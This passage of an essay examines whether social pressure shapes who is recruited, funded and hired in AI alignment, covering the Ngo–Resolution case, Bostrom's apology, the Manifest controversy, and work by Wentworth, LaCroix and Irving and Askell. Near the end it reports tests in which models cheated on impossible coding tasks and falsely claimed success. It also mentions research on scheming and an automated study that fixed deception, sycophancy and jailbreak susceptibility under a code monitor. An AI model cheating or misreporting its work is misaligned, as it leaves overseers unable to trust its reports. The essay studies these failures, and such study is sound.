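A larger funder could measure the effect of reputational concerns by having its staff score every proposal for merit before anyone discusses its reputational risk. Suppose donors then declined 10% of the ordinary proposals that scored above the funding threshold, and 60% of the reputationally risky ones with the same scores. The gap of 50 percentage points would measure how much factors other than merit affected the decisions, and the funder could publish it without naming applicants.

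## Checking who is trained and hired

Donors influence which projects survive, but other people choose who works on them. Newcomers to alignment typically read about it online, take an introductory course, compete for a research fellowship and then look for a job. They make the early choices themselves, and a fairly small number of mentors and employers make the later ones. Social pressure could change who works in the field at any of these points, because selectors might reject people for their opinions, or people with those opinions might never apply.

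### First contact

In their 2024 study of the field, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University describe how an imaginary computer science undergraduate enters it. They say real people follow much the same path. The student worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. These discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing the risks from AI, and she takes a job at a company that builds language models.

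If the forums had put this student off at nineteen, she would have chosen another career, and no survey of alignment researchers would have reached her. A student's first contact with the field may therefore matter a great deal to the critics' claim, but it is the hardest stage to study.

What a newcomer reads first also affects which kinds of research she knows about. One who arrived through effective altruism and its career advice thought for six months that working on alignment meant getting good at machine-learning engineering and joining a company like Anthropic. The newcomer learned of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, only by deliberately looking for other views. When the subject came up, most colleagues doing mainstream work had never heard of it and were curious, and they didn't sneer at it.

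That is only one person's experience, but it suggests that unfamiliarity can keep people out of a research area even when nobody would punish them for entering it. If so, clearer introductions might help more than greater tolerance. A reader of Transformer's article on insularity similarly complained that researchers who speak mostly to each other never learn to explain their work to the public, whereas climate scientists at least made theirs understandable.

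Many newcomers next take a course from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches the basics of AI safety. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a reference page compiled from other sources, says that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 cohort work full-time in AI safety. It also puts the cost of each career change at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme.

The 37% doesn't measure how many people the course recruited, because some of them would have entered the field anyway. It is even weaker evidence about social pressure. The other 63% could include students who hadn't graduated, people who applied for jobs and didn't get them, and people who decided that the risks were exaggerated. The critics' claim concerns only those who left because they disliked how the community treated doubters, and the published figure would be the same whether that was two people in a hundred or forty.

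### What Ahmed and her colleagues studied

The imaginary undergraduate comes from the most detailed academic study of how this community shapes its members. Ahmed and her colleagues examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions to learn which social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the community together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper proposing a code of conduct for the field, describes their work as an ethnography, meaning a study that observes a group's activities instead of running an experiment.

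They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups had come together around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. The practices that brought in new members also produced much of the community's research, so recruitment and research strengthened each other.

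Each of the four channels could teach a newcomer something besides facts about AI:

- Forums and career advisers tell her which problems matter and which jobs would let her work on them.
- Forecasts give her a date to plan around. If she expects human-level AI in five years, a six-year doctorate looks like a poor choice.
- Research papers show her which methods and terms her future colleagues use.
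- Prize competitions tell her what kind of work the judges want, and may give her the money to do it.

All of this can happen without anyone punishing dissent. A student could come to share the community's views because the evidence persuaded her, or because almost everything she read came from people who already held them. Ahmed and her colleagues show how such one-sided reading could lead a student to agree, but they didn't design their study to measure how often it does.

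They also found that the community remained influential after losing a major donor. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year. Members of the community continued to shape debates from jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Its methods of training and recruitment evidently didn't depend on one donor, though they may have depended on several large ones.

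Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats the culture described in the study as a force behind much of today's research and policymaking. *Epistemic Norms* accepts the study's account of tight networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation, and warns of an intellectual monoculture. But it criticises the study for not setting minimum standards for research. It proposes requiring researchers to document their methods, disclose the results of adversarial testing and share their materials, so that outsiders can challenge a claim even if its authors all know each other.

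That criticism is a little unfair, since Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe a culture, not to reform it. A more serious limitation of the study is the lack of a comparison. Physicists and economists also have specialist jargon, prizes and favourite career paths. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out the AI ethics community, which focuses more on the present harms of AI systems, so we can't tell from the study whether alignment researchers are any more closed than AI ethics researchers. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, one reader complained that its introduction never made the main finding clear.

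Research on collaborations offers some support for this picture. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that people in AI safety and AI ethics mostly collaborated within their own field, and that the connections between the two were fragile. A newcomer to AI ethics might therefore meet just as little disagreement as a newcomer to AI safety.

### Competing for a mentor

After an introductory course, an ambitious newcomer may apply to a programme like ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which admits about 4% of applicants. If MATS tripled its places over the same period, an applicant's chance of admission would have fallen to about 15% of what it was.

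A large number of applicants could make the field either more or less open to unusual people. Mentors with hundreds of applications are freer to pick someone brilliant with odd interests. But they also have little time to read each one, which tempts them to choose people whose skills and references they already understand. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show which happens more often.

The supply of mentors also steers people towards particular topics. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its parts: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some researchers in natural language processing, the older field of how computers handle language, complain that the trainees ignore mainstream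 conferences and rediscover existing methods. A student who chooses interpretability because advisors and funding are available isn't censoring herself, but her education may be narrower than she realises.

Some people in the field worry that mentorship could gradually lead researchers to aim for work that respected people call good, instead of good alignment research. Nobody can yet check whether a theory about aligning superintelligent systems would work, so senior researchers have to judge it by argument and taste. Trainees notice which work the senior researchers praise and produce more of it. Those who do this well become senior themselves and judge the next generation by similar standards.

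This could happen even if every mentor tries to be fair. It could also happen without a protected belief, because a trainee could copy her mentor's taste in mathematical problems as easily as his politics. But it would make a protected belief last longer, since anyone whose work conflicted with it would find it harder to reach a position to judge others.

Apprentices in most sciences learn their teachers' taste, and much of what they learn is useful. A good mentor can save a student months by telling her that her idea failed ten years ago. Standards can also change when results disappoint. Transformer notes that Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work in late 2025, while the subject was still fashionable among trainees.

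One proposed test is to have judges compare anonymised alignment proposals point by point. Suppose 20 judges rate the same 40 proposals, and each judge sees the names on half of them. If a famous name raises a proposal's average score from 5 to 7, the judges are giving two points for reputation. Some of that may be sensible, since a person's record is evidence about whether she can finish a project, but reputation shouldn't affect whether judges think a proof is correct. Anonymity wouldn't remove preferences that all the judges share, so at least some judges would have to come from other fields.

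### A parallel academic world

Universities can bring in outside judges, for example through peer review, but alignment researchers have good reasons to avoid doing so. Even at the fastest conferences, peer review takes about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Reviewers are often unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had chatbots do their reviewing that a leading machine-learning conference publicly condemned the practice. Researchers who expect powerful AI within two years may also think writing for a journal is a waste of time.

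The field therefore built its own system, in which young researchers can train, get funding and publish outside universities. Transformer argues that this solved some of academia's problems but also means that ideas get less scrutiny and people crowd into a few research areas. The article relies mostly on interviews, so it is better at explaining how insularity arises than at measuring it.

Some of the gatekeeping is explicit. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. This rule keeps the discussion expert, but it means that a professor who has never used LessWrong has to prove herself by the existing members' standards.

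Insiders have also kept away from academia. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that non-academic safety researchers had told him they didn't publish in traditional venues because they were too busy, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason worries critics most, because people who feel no need for outside readers won't notice which objections they are missing.

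Academics outside the field have prejudices too. Saphra compared their suspicion of it to what they feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A doctoral student who admitted an interest in existential risk might once have harmed her standing in her own department. So a newcomer could face pressure from both outside academics and the alignment community, and joining the community would partly be an escape from the academics' pressure.

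Insularity might also affect research results. A paper discussed by Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The paper argues that people who already expect rogue behaviour may read too much into ambiguous evidence, especially when a small group of friends writes most of the papers. It takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for more rigorous experiments. A trainee who learned to interpret a model's behaviour only from that group would probably adopt its threshold for calling something a scheme, whether or not that threshold was right.

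### Getting a job

Employers have a practical reason to favour people they know. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier when he could simply message someone. An unfamiliar applicant was "literally a random person from the internet" whom he would have to investigate. If two applicants are equally good, the one who socialises with people in the field is easier to assess, which gives her an advantage even if Altair doesn't care what either of them believes.

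A trial period can reduce that advantage by giving an employer direct evidence. In *Researcher (expression of interest)*, the non-profit Alignment Research Center offers visits of one to three months and expects to invite a third to a half of its visitors to stay. It expects to hire people directly into permanent jobs only if they have a "legible research track-record". The visits give an unknown researcher a way in, if she can get one and can afford to leave whatever she was doing.

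In its *Research Scientist* advertisement, FAR.AI welcomes unconventional backgrounds and lists new and under-explored alignment ideas among the things an applicant might bring. An unconventional background could mean a degree in biology or a history of saying things that anger colleagues, and an employer might welcome the first much more than the second.

Researchers can also apply for grants and work elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute before he helped to start Resolution, a non-profit discussed below. At the institute, he and his colleagues reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. Irving said that about 100 were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short of what it needed to support them. Some good applicants may therefore have missed out because there wasn't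 enough money. Irving had promoted the fund partly as a way to bring independent ideas and expertise into the field.

These criteria and acceptance rates are very little help in judging whether applicants' opinions affect their chances. Nobody has published a comparison of how applicants who openly disagreed with the community fared against equally qualified applicants who didn't. An employer could test this by removing names and social media links from half its applications before the first round, then checking whether the same kinds of people got interviews in both halves.

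### How a small deterrent could change the field

A norm can change who joins even if every selector ignores politics. Suppose 1,000 people are considering a career in alignment and 100 of them are unusually independent, meaning that they follow an argument even when their friends dislike the conclusion. Stories about social penalties deter half of these 100, but only a tenth of the other 900. That leaves 50 independent people and 810 others:

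50 / (50 + 810) ≈ 5.8%

Independent people have fallen from 10% of the candidates to 5.8%. If a programme picks 40 candidates at random, it will get an average of about 2.3 independent people instead of four. A newcomer would be much more likely to go through training without meeting anyone who argues with the mentors.

The outcome depends on how the two groups differ and how often people are deterred. They could be deterred before the course, again before the fellowship, and again before the job application.

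| Independent people deterred each time | Others deterred each time | Independent share after one stage | After three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 12.5% | 19.1% |

In the third row, the field loses many people but its composition doesn't change. In the last row, the community's reputation for argument puts off ordinary applicants more than independent ones. That could well describe LessWrong in its early years, when people joined partly because they enjoyed disagreeing with each other.

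Selectors can also restore the independent share of trainees without recovering the people who never applied. If a programme admits 5% of ordinary applicants and 10% of independent ones, the 860 remaining candidates will produce about 40 ordinary trainees and five independent ones, so the independent share rises to 11%. Without deterrence, the same admission rates would have produced ten independent trainees.

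Nobody has measured the important numbers in this example. We don't know what share of potential alignment researchers are unusually independent, or what fraction of them, or of the others, stay away because of social penalties. Even the total number of potential researchers is uncertain, because a course or fellowship can count its applicants but not the people who considered applying and didn't. AE Studio surveyed people who had already joined the field, so its surveys can't fill this gap.

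There isn't an agreed way to identify independent thinkers either. Someone who publicly disagrees with colleagues may be brave or may enjoy attention, while a researcher who rarely argues may quietly change her work whenever the evidence requires it. A study that counted only outspoken people would probably misjudge how many independent thinkers the field had lost.

### Ngo's offer from Resolution

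In 2026, Resolution offered Richard Ngo a job and then withdrew the offer over his political opinions. This is a rare case in which an employer seems to have already judged the researcher good enough for the job. Resolution is a new non-profit whose founders include researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute. It launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. It combines mathematical theory with experiments, hoping that at least one approach will give people more confidence that a superintelligent system is safe before anyone trains it.

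By Ngo's account, he had informal conversations with three of Resolution's leaders, including Irving, all of whom already knew him. They offered him a job as a staff research scientist working on agent foundations, with nobody to manage, and he signed a few days later. He then told one of them about a politics curriculum he had been running, and suggested holding the next round before he started the job so that people wouldn't think it was part of his work for Resolution.

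The curriculum's topics included what Ngo calls the feminisation of academia, racial differences in IQ and anti-white racism, along with psychoanalysis and rationalist essays. He expected Resolution to express concern or ask him not to run it. Instead, two of its leaders withdrew the offer. Ngo says Irving later told him that he was more worried about Ngo's tweets than the curriculum, and cited a thread about national identity. Irving hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment, and thought some might not join if they heard about such posts. He also said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

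Ngo had just lost the job when he wrote this, and he now advises people against working at Resolution. But he admits that he should have mentioned the curriculum before accepting. He thought accepting first would show them that he didn't insist on running the curriculum, but he doesn't think they understood it that way.

Resolution's public announcements explain why it might worry so much about recruitment, though they don't discuss Ngo. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the money depends on a combination of successful hiring and Resolution's need for computing power. Coefficient is its only funder to begin with. A listing on effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* says that Resolution plans to grow to more than 60 staff within six months. An organisation that needs to attract dozens of strangers quickly has more reason than a group of five friends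 to care how its first employees look.

That doesn't show how large the recruitment problem would have been. Suppose half of the people who get an offer normally accept, so Resolution needs to make 120 offers to fill 60 posts. If 5% of those who would have accepted refused because of Ngo, it would need to make about 126. If 30% refused, it would need to make about 171. Six extra offers seem worth making to have a good researcher, unless one of the people who refused was better than Ngo. He didn't get the impression that any particular candidate had complained, so Resolution may have been guessing too.

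Readers disagreed about how offensive Ngo's posts were. One found the thread that Irving cited quite tame. Another checked Ngo's 20 most recent posts and found reposts about the claim that races differ innately in intelligence and about the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. Several objected to his reposting an account that promoted deportation and whose messages they considered racist. Ngo said he believed he had reposted it only once and hadn't known what else it published. He called many of its messages exaggerated and distasteful, but thought they contained some truth and declined to call them reprehensible.

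Some readers thought Resolution's stated worry about recruits was a polite cover for political dislike of Ngo. One reader replied that people who wanted to exclude a political opponent wouldn't have offered him a job. Someone answered that they hadn't yet seen the curriculum when they made the offer. How Resolution treats Ngo's research from now on could show which reading is right. Its grant includes a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere. If it would willingly pay for his work at another institution, it probably objects to being associated with him as his employer, not to his ideas about agents.

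If Ngo's account is accurate, this is strong evidence that a social penalty exists, because he identifies the opinions, the decision and the reason. It is also a selection effect, though a tiny one. It is weaker evidence that alignment lost important knowledge. Ngo told Resolution that he didn't intend to spend much of his time there on politics, so he would mostly have done research on agent foundations. He can still do that research, though he may have fewer colleagues to discuss it with.

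He does think political taboos harm the field's understanding of AI. He argues that colonialism is the best available example of how more capable groups disempower less capable ones, and that people are too scared to analyse it honestly. But he praises Daniel Kokotajlo for writing about the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent for an AI takeover. Kokotajlo became one of the best-known people in the field, which suggests that researchers can study at least some of this history without ruining their careers. Claims about race and intelligence carry a much larger penalty, and their relevance to agent foundations is harder to see.

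Resolution may also have turned Ngo down to make the field less insular. If his posts would deter academics who know nothing about the rationalist community and dislike permissive norms about speech, rejecting him could widen the range of people Resolution hires. The organisation seems to want more than narrow engineering skill, since it has advertised research positions in a philosophy programme. One of Ngo's critics still agreed with him that original work on superintelligence will require following ideas that make people uncomfortable, and thought it would be a bad sign if Resolution couldn't handle that.

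### Who has most to lose

Ngo's claim that such decisions weigh most on younger and less wealthy researchers is partly about money. Someone with $12,000 in savings who spends $4,000 a month can last three months without a salary, about as long as the longest trial visit at the Alignment Research Center. Between half and two-thirds of the center's visitors can expect to leave without a permanent job. Ngo, who made money at OpenAI, can wait much longer for an employer who doesn't mind his posts.

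Many junior researchers start with little money. The average computer science doctoral student receives roughly a fifth of what a typical member of OpenAI's technical staff earns, according to Transformer. A beginner also depends more on the goodwill of a few people, because she has no body of work for strangers to judge. If her mentor stops recommending her, she may lose access to several employers at once. Ngo's readers already knew his research, and many took his side in public. An unknown applicant who got the same treatment might never learn why, and few people would notice if she complained.

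In Clark and her colleagues' survey of psychology professors, those who probably had tenure censored themselves about as much as those who didn't, so job security may matter less than Ngo thinks. But even the untenured professors had academic posts, and the survey didn't measure savings, so the comparison is weak evidence about a 23-year-old who hopes to get her first fellowship.

Young researchers also have some advantages. They attract less attention, can write under pseudonyms, and haven't spent fifteen years learning skills that only a few organisations want. A programmer who leaves alignment at 23 can probably find well-paid work elsewhere. Resolution worried about being associated with a fairly well-known early hire, and it might not have examined an intern's tweets so closely.

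The reaction to Ngo's post suggests how the effect could spread beyond him. One commenter assumed that right-wing people in AI already tend to hide their politics to avoid consequences like Ngo's, and guessed that Resolution was excluding no more than 10% of its potential recruits. If he is right that they hide their politics, many of them could still get hired, but they would have to stay quiet. A junior researcher who reads about the case may decide to stay quiet too, even if no employer would have checked her opinions.

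To test Ngo's claim, someone would have to survey junior and senior researchers about what they had kept to themselves and how many months they could live without a salary. If people with two months of savings held back much more than people of the same age with two years of savings, money would probably be part of the reason. If age mattered and savings didn't, beginners would more likely be holding back because they depend on mentors and references, and a grant to cover their rent probably wouldn't make them much more willing to speak up.

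## Testing the objections: useful norms, other causes and whether the skill matters

A junior researcher who keeps quiet after reading about Ngo's case loses something, but her silence may benefit the field. Defenders of restrictive norms say these norms save time, keep outsiders willing to listen and retain colleagues who would otherwise leave.

### What the norms protect

The time lost is the easiest part to estimate. If each of the 620 or so technical staff in AI safety spent five hours reading and arguing about one scandal, the field would lose 3,100 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Few of these arguments lead to a decision that anyone in the field could make. A researcher who expects very powerful AI within three years has a good reason other than fear to skip them.

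The field also needs lawmakers, academics and AI companies to take its warnings seriously. An official who reads that safety researchers spend their weekends with people who write about race and IQ may never consider the argument about AI. Researchers who took no part would unfairly lose the official's attention too.

Permissive norms can drive people away too. Suppose a Black researcher is choosing between two workshops, and at one somebody is likely to ask her over dinner whether people like her are less intelligent on average. She may choose the other because she would rather talk about her work, even if she thinks nobody should forbid the question. She isn't necessarily a less independent thinker than the people who attend the first. Many people pursue strange ideas in their own subject but don't want to do so in every other, so a group that welcomes all unpopular opinions can lose some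 of its most original candidates.

The critics' best answer is that how much harm a norm does depends on what it requires. Keeping a subject out of a workshop does little harm, because people can discuss it elsewhere. Requiring them to affirm a conclusion they haven't examined does much more, because they have to claim knowledge they lack and may then bend their standards of evidence to defend the claim, which is how the damage spreads in Alexander's parable. A penalty that follows someone from one setting to another, as Ngo's posts followed him to Resolution, also does more harm than a rule about dinner conversation.

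### Bostrom's apology

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published an apology for an email he had sent to an internet mailing list in the mid-1990s, when he was in his early twenties. In the email he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He explained that he was apologizing because he had heard someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting and said it didn't represent his views, then or now. He wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups wasn't his area, and that he would leave it to people who knew more.

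That last statement caused much of the argument. Many readers thought an apology for a racist email should reject the idea outright, and that a famous philosopher who declined to do so was lending it support. Others thought he had only admitted ignorance about a subject he didn't study. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, condemned his words within days and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. Some members of the movement complained that the Centre had claimed to speak for everyone and hadn't made clear whether it was condemning the old email or the new apology.

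A researcher gives up nothing by obeying a norm against slurs, but a norm that requires a definite answer to an empirical question can conflict with honesty when the person asked says he doesn't know. The critics therefore have a strong case against requiring an answer and a very weak one against banning slurs. People who defend or attack "the norms" as a whole tend to miss this difference.

How much the episode harmed Bostrom is unclear. Oxford investigated, and he later reported that the university had judged his apology sincere and did not consider him a racist. His institute closed in April 2024, but the closure may not have been a punishment. The institute said that the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, more than two years before the apology. The dispute had no obvious connection with his arguments about AI, which researchers continued to use.

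### The Manifest conference

Manifest is a conference about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In June 2024 it took place at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue that Habryka's organisation runs. It isn't an alignment conference, but many people from the same circles went. A week later the Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven, including Manifest, had given a platform to people with links to scientific racism. An anonymous attendee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had enjoyed much of the conference but had felt uncomfortable with some people's interest in racial differences.

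Austin Chen, one of the organisers, replied that they had invited only a handful of controversial speakers, and had done so because of their other work. He reported that people who filled in the feedback form gave Manifest an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend. This is good evidence that most of the people who came were happy, but it can't tell us about anyone who stayed away. If 90 people give an event an average of 9, and another 30 who would have given it a 2 never buy a ticket, the average for all 120 would be

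(90 × 9 + 30 × 2) / 120 = 7.25

Organisers who excluded such speakers could be misled in the same way, because people who resented the exclusion would have stayed at home. The organisers would also have to decide whose discomfort counts, because if any group could remove a speaker by threatening not to come, the programme would depend on who made the most convincing threats.

The norm in these circles may be narrower than its opponents suggest. Some people who dislike a preoccupation with differences between racial groups are willing to discuss whether intelligence is heritable or whether parents should be able to select embryos. They object to treating group differences as an important question because they can't think of a practical decision that depends on the answer. Someone who thinks such decisions exist would say they have their priorities wrong, and the two could argue about that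 without either calling the other a coward or a bigot.

The best-documented person whom permissive norms drove away is Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, and Lightcone lost grants as a result. Ngo lost a job because of a restrictive norm. These cases show that both kinds of norm can do harm, but a few cases can't show which kind drives away more good researchers. To find out, someone would have to ask people who left the field or turned down an offer what had put them off. The questions would have to mention both possibilities, because a survey that asked only about censorship would miss the people whom permissive norms drove away.

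### Easy problems and visible progress

People may also blame social pressure for research gaps that have other causes. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thought the field had settled on easy problems rather than those that might decide whether humanity survives, and taboos played almost no part in his explanation of why.

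Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work, though nobody has punished her. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces some small results, feels that he is making progress, and gets another grant. Wentworth adds that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but that the field would select for them whether or not they were.

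This kind of selection works fast. Suppose 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one, and that each year 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second produce enough to carry on. After three years the numbers left are

100 × 0.8³ ≈ 51 and 100 × 0.2³ ≈ 1

A visitor who found 51 people on one problem and one on the other might suspect a taboo.

Wentworth thinks newcomers also flinch from hard problems. In his example, Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, and wonders whether the overseers could manage without trustworthy sensors. She can't see how to begin, so within seconds she turns to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards. He says that most often she never asks whether the easier work helps, because her friends act as if it does. This is a social influence, but it works through approval and doesn't require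 a penalty for doubt.

He describes a similar process at the companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI listens to two safety thinkers and adopts the theory that is easier to reconcile with racing. Some of the people in Ngo's history of the field might fit this description. The theory could become company policy even if every employee felt free to criticise it.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he thinks attract fairly typical science students. He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. He wants to recruit physicists and have them form a mostly separate community, where progress on those problems would earn them praise. He therefore partly agrees with the critics, since he assumes that researchers' choices depend on what the people around them admire.

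LessWrong users who later reviewed the essay disagreed about it. One wrote that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical backgrounds of MATS scholars, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for tractable problems. Another found his account of flinching insightful, but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

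Wentworth and the reviewer who defended tractable problems could each be right about different people. Suppose progress on a hard problem is worth 100 units and progress on an easy one is worth 5. A graduate with a 1% chance of progress on the hard problem and a 60% chance on the easy one can expect 1 unit from the hard problem and 3 from the easy one, so she should choose the easy one. Someone with a 10% chance on the hard problem can expect 10 units from it, so he should choose the hard one.

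### Telling the causes apart

Pay, access to powerful models and the success of deep learning could also explain why some questions attract few researchers. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, has advanced mostly through experiments, often with tricks that nobody derived from theory. Many researchers expect to make deep learning systems safe through experiments too. When Yudkowsky's institute, which had championed agent foundations, lost hope of solving alignment in time, many people took this as a sign that theory had failed.

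Each of these causes should leave traces that social pressure wouldn't.

| Cause | What we would expect to see | What social pressure would produce instead |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | People drop hard questions whether or not they are embarrassing, and return when someone finds a method | People avoid embarrassing questions even when good methods exist |
| Pay | People move to a topic soon after salaries for it rise | Higher salaries attract few people unless they can also work anonymously |
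| Access to models | Company staff study questions that outsiders can't, and outsiders start when a suitable model becomes public | People avoid the question inside and outside the companies |
| Success of deep learning | Interest in theory falls throughout computer science, including in places with no social ties to the field | Interest falls mainly among people who share friends, employers or donors |

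Agent foundations research seems to be limited by its difficulty, and the success of deep learning made this worse. The field is unfashionable, but few people are embarrassed by it, and the newcomer who discovered it late found colleagues more curious than hostile. Difficulty explains less about why people dismissed slowing AI, because they kept working on technical problems that looked just as hard. Research on digital minds recovered when new donors funded it, though the questions were no easier than before. The obstacle was therefore mostly money, which one donor had withheld partly for reputational reasons.

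The critics can reply that these causes combine. If people avoid a question for ten years, nobody develops methods for answering it, so it becomes hard to answer. This may sometimes happen, but to show that it did, the critics would need evidence that people avoided the question before it looked hopeless. They would also have to accept that ending the social penalty might no longer help much.

### Language without a theory of language

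Even if critics are right that social pressure has made researchers worse at thinking about minds and language, this matters for alignment only if the work needs that skill. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) appears to show that it does. LaCroix argues that people can't robustly align an AI system's values with their own unless they and the system can communicate in language.

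LaCroix starts from what economists call principal-agent problems, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). A car owner who pays a mechanic, for example, can't tell which repairs the car needs. LaCroix says misaligned aims alone don't create such a problem, because an owner who knew everything the mechanic knew could write a contract that made him do only the necessary work. The problem can also arise when both parties share an aim. If I think of a number and we both win a prize when you guess it, we want the same thing, but you will probably guess wrong because only I know the number.

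LaCroix concludes that a lack of shared information is the real source of these problems, including the problem of aligning AI. Solving them therefore requires a way to pass on information, and harder cases require a richer one. Language is the richest we know of, because people can combine a limited number of words into an unlimited number of sentences. His second argument is that language could make the objectives of AI systems more flexible. Early AI programs failed partly because programmers had to write rigid rules for every situation. Modern systems learn their behaviour, but programmers still specify a rigid objective to drive the learning. He says neither argument is definitive.

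A weakness of the first argument is that full information solves the owner's problem only if she can also enforce the contract, for example by refusing to pay. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation and that contracts need adequate incentives. People might know a much more capable AI system's exact goals and still have no way to stop it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't help the critics much, because LaCroix's claim is about what the two parties can do, and people can communicate very well without a correct theory of how they do it. A four-year-old, for example, can explain which cup she wants. Since LaCroix wrote his draft, language models have become able to follow complicated instructions in ordinary English. Their developers achieved this mostly by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without first having to settle whether Davis or Alexander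 was right about categories.

However, communicating a request clearly doesn't ensure that a model will carry it out honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own tests of their models on impossible coding tasks. The models understood the request, but Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

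### Whether people are good enough judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made a more direct case for studying minds, specifically human minds. If developers train a system on biased or confused human feedback, it can learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong, without intending to deceive. Geoffrey Irving, who later helped found Resolution, was then at OpenAI, and he and Askell announced with the paper that the company was hiring full-time social scientists.

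They concentrated on debate. In a simple version they tried with people, two debaters can see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge can't. One debater has to lie. Both can describe the picture and draw rectangles on it, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won, because she could narrow the disagreement to a smaller and smaller area until one pixel settled it. But when they tried a debate about theoretical computer science in front of laypeople, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge chose the liar.

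Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A good judge would reach correct answers that she couldn't have found alone, while a judge who welcomes any argument for something she already believes would reward misleading ones. This is the clearest way a protected belief could damage alignment, because if all the judges held it, training would teach the system to argue for it even with misleading arguments.

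Adding judges might not help. If 11 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time on some topic, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one judge.

An organisation could reduce this problem without changing its own researchers' habits by choosing judges from outside the field, who have different biases. Irving and Askell also hoped that training would improve judges, as it has improved people who forecast world events. They asked whether someone who judges well in one subject also judges well in others. The critics need an answer too, because their claim depends on bad reasoning spreading beyond the protected topic.

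The paper is a good argument for hiring psychologists who know how to design experiments. It is weaker support for the idea that every alignment researcher needs a sound theory of mind, and none of its proposals depends on settling what categories are for.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the strongest evidence so far that some alignment work needs neither such a theory nor many trained people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the work to AI agents. The version on Anthropic's blog had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

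They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Four agents first surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results. Each of the five chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and started again.

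The agents weren't allowed to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a separate Claude monitor read their code to enforce this. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each failure had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on each. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score

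(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

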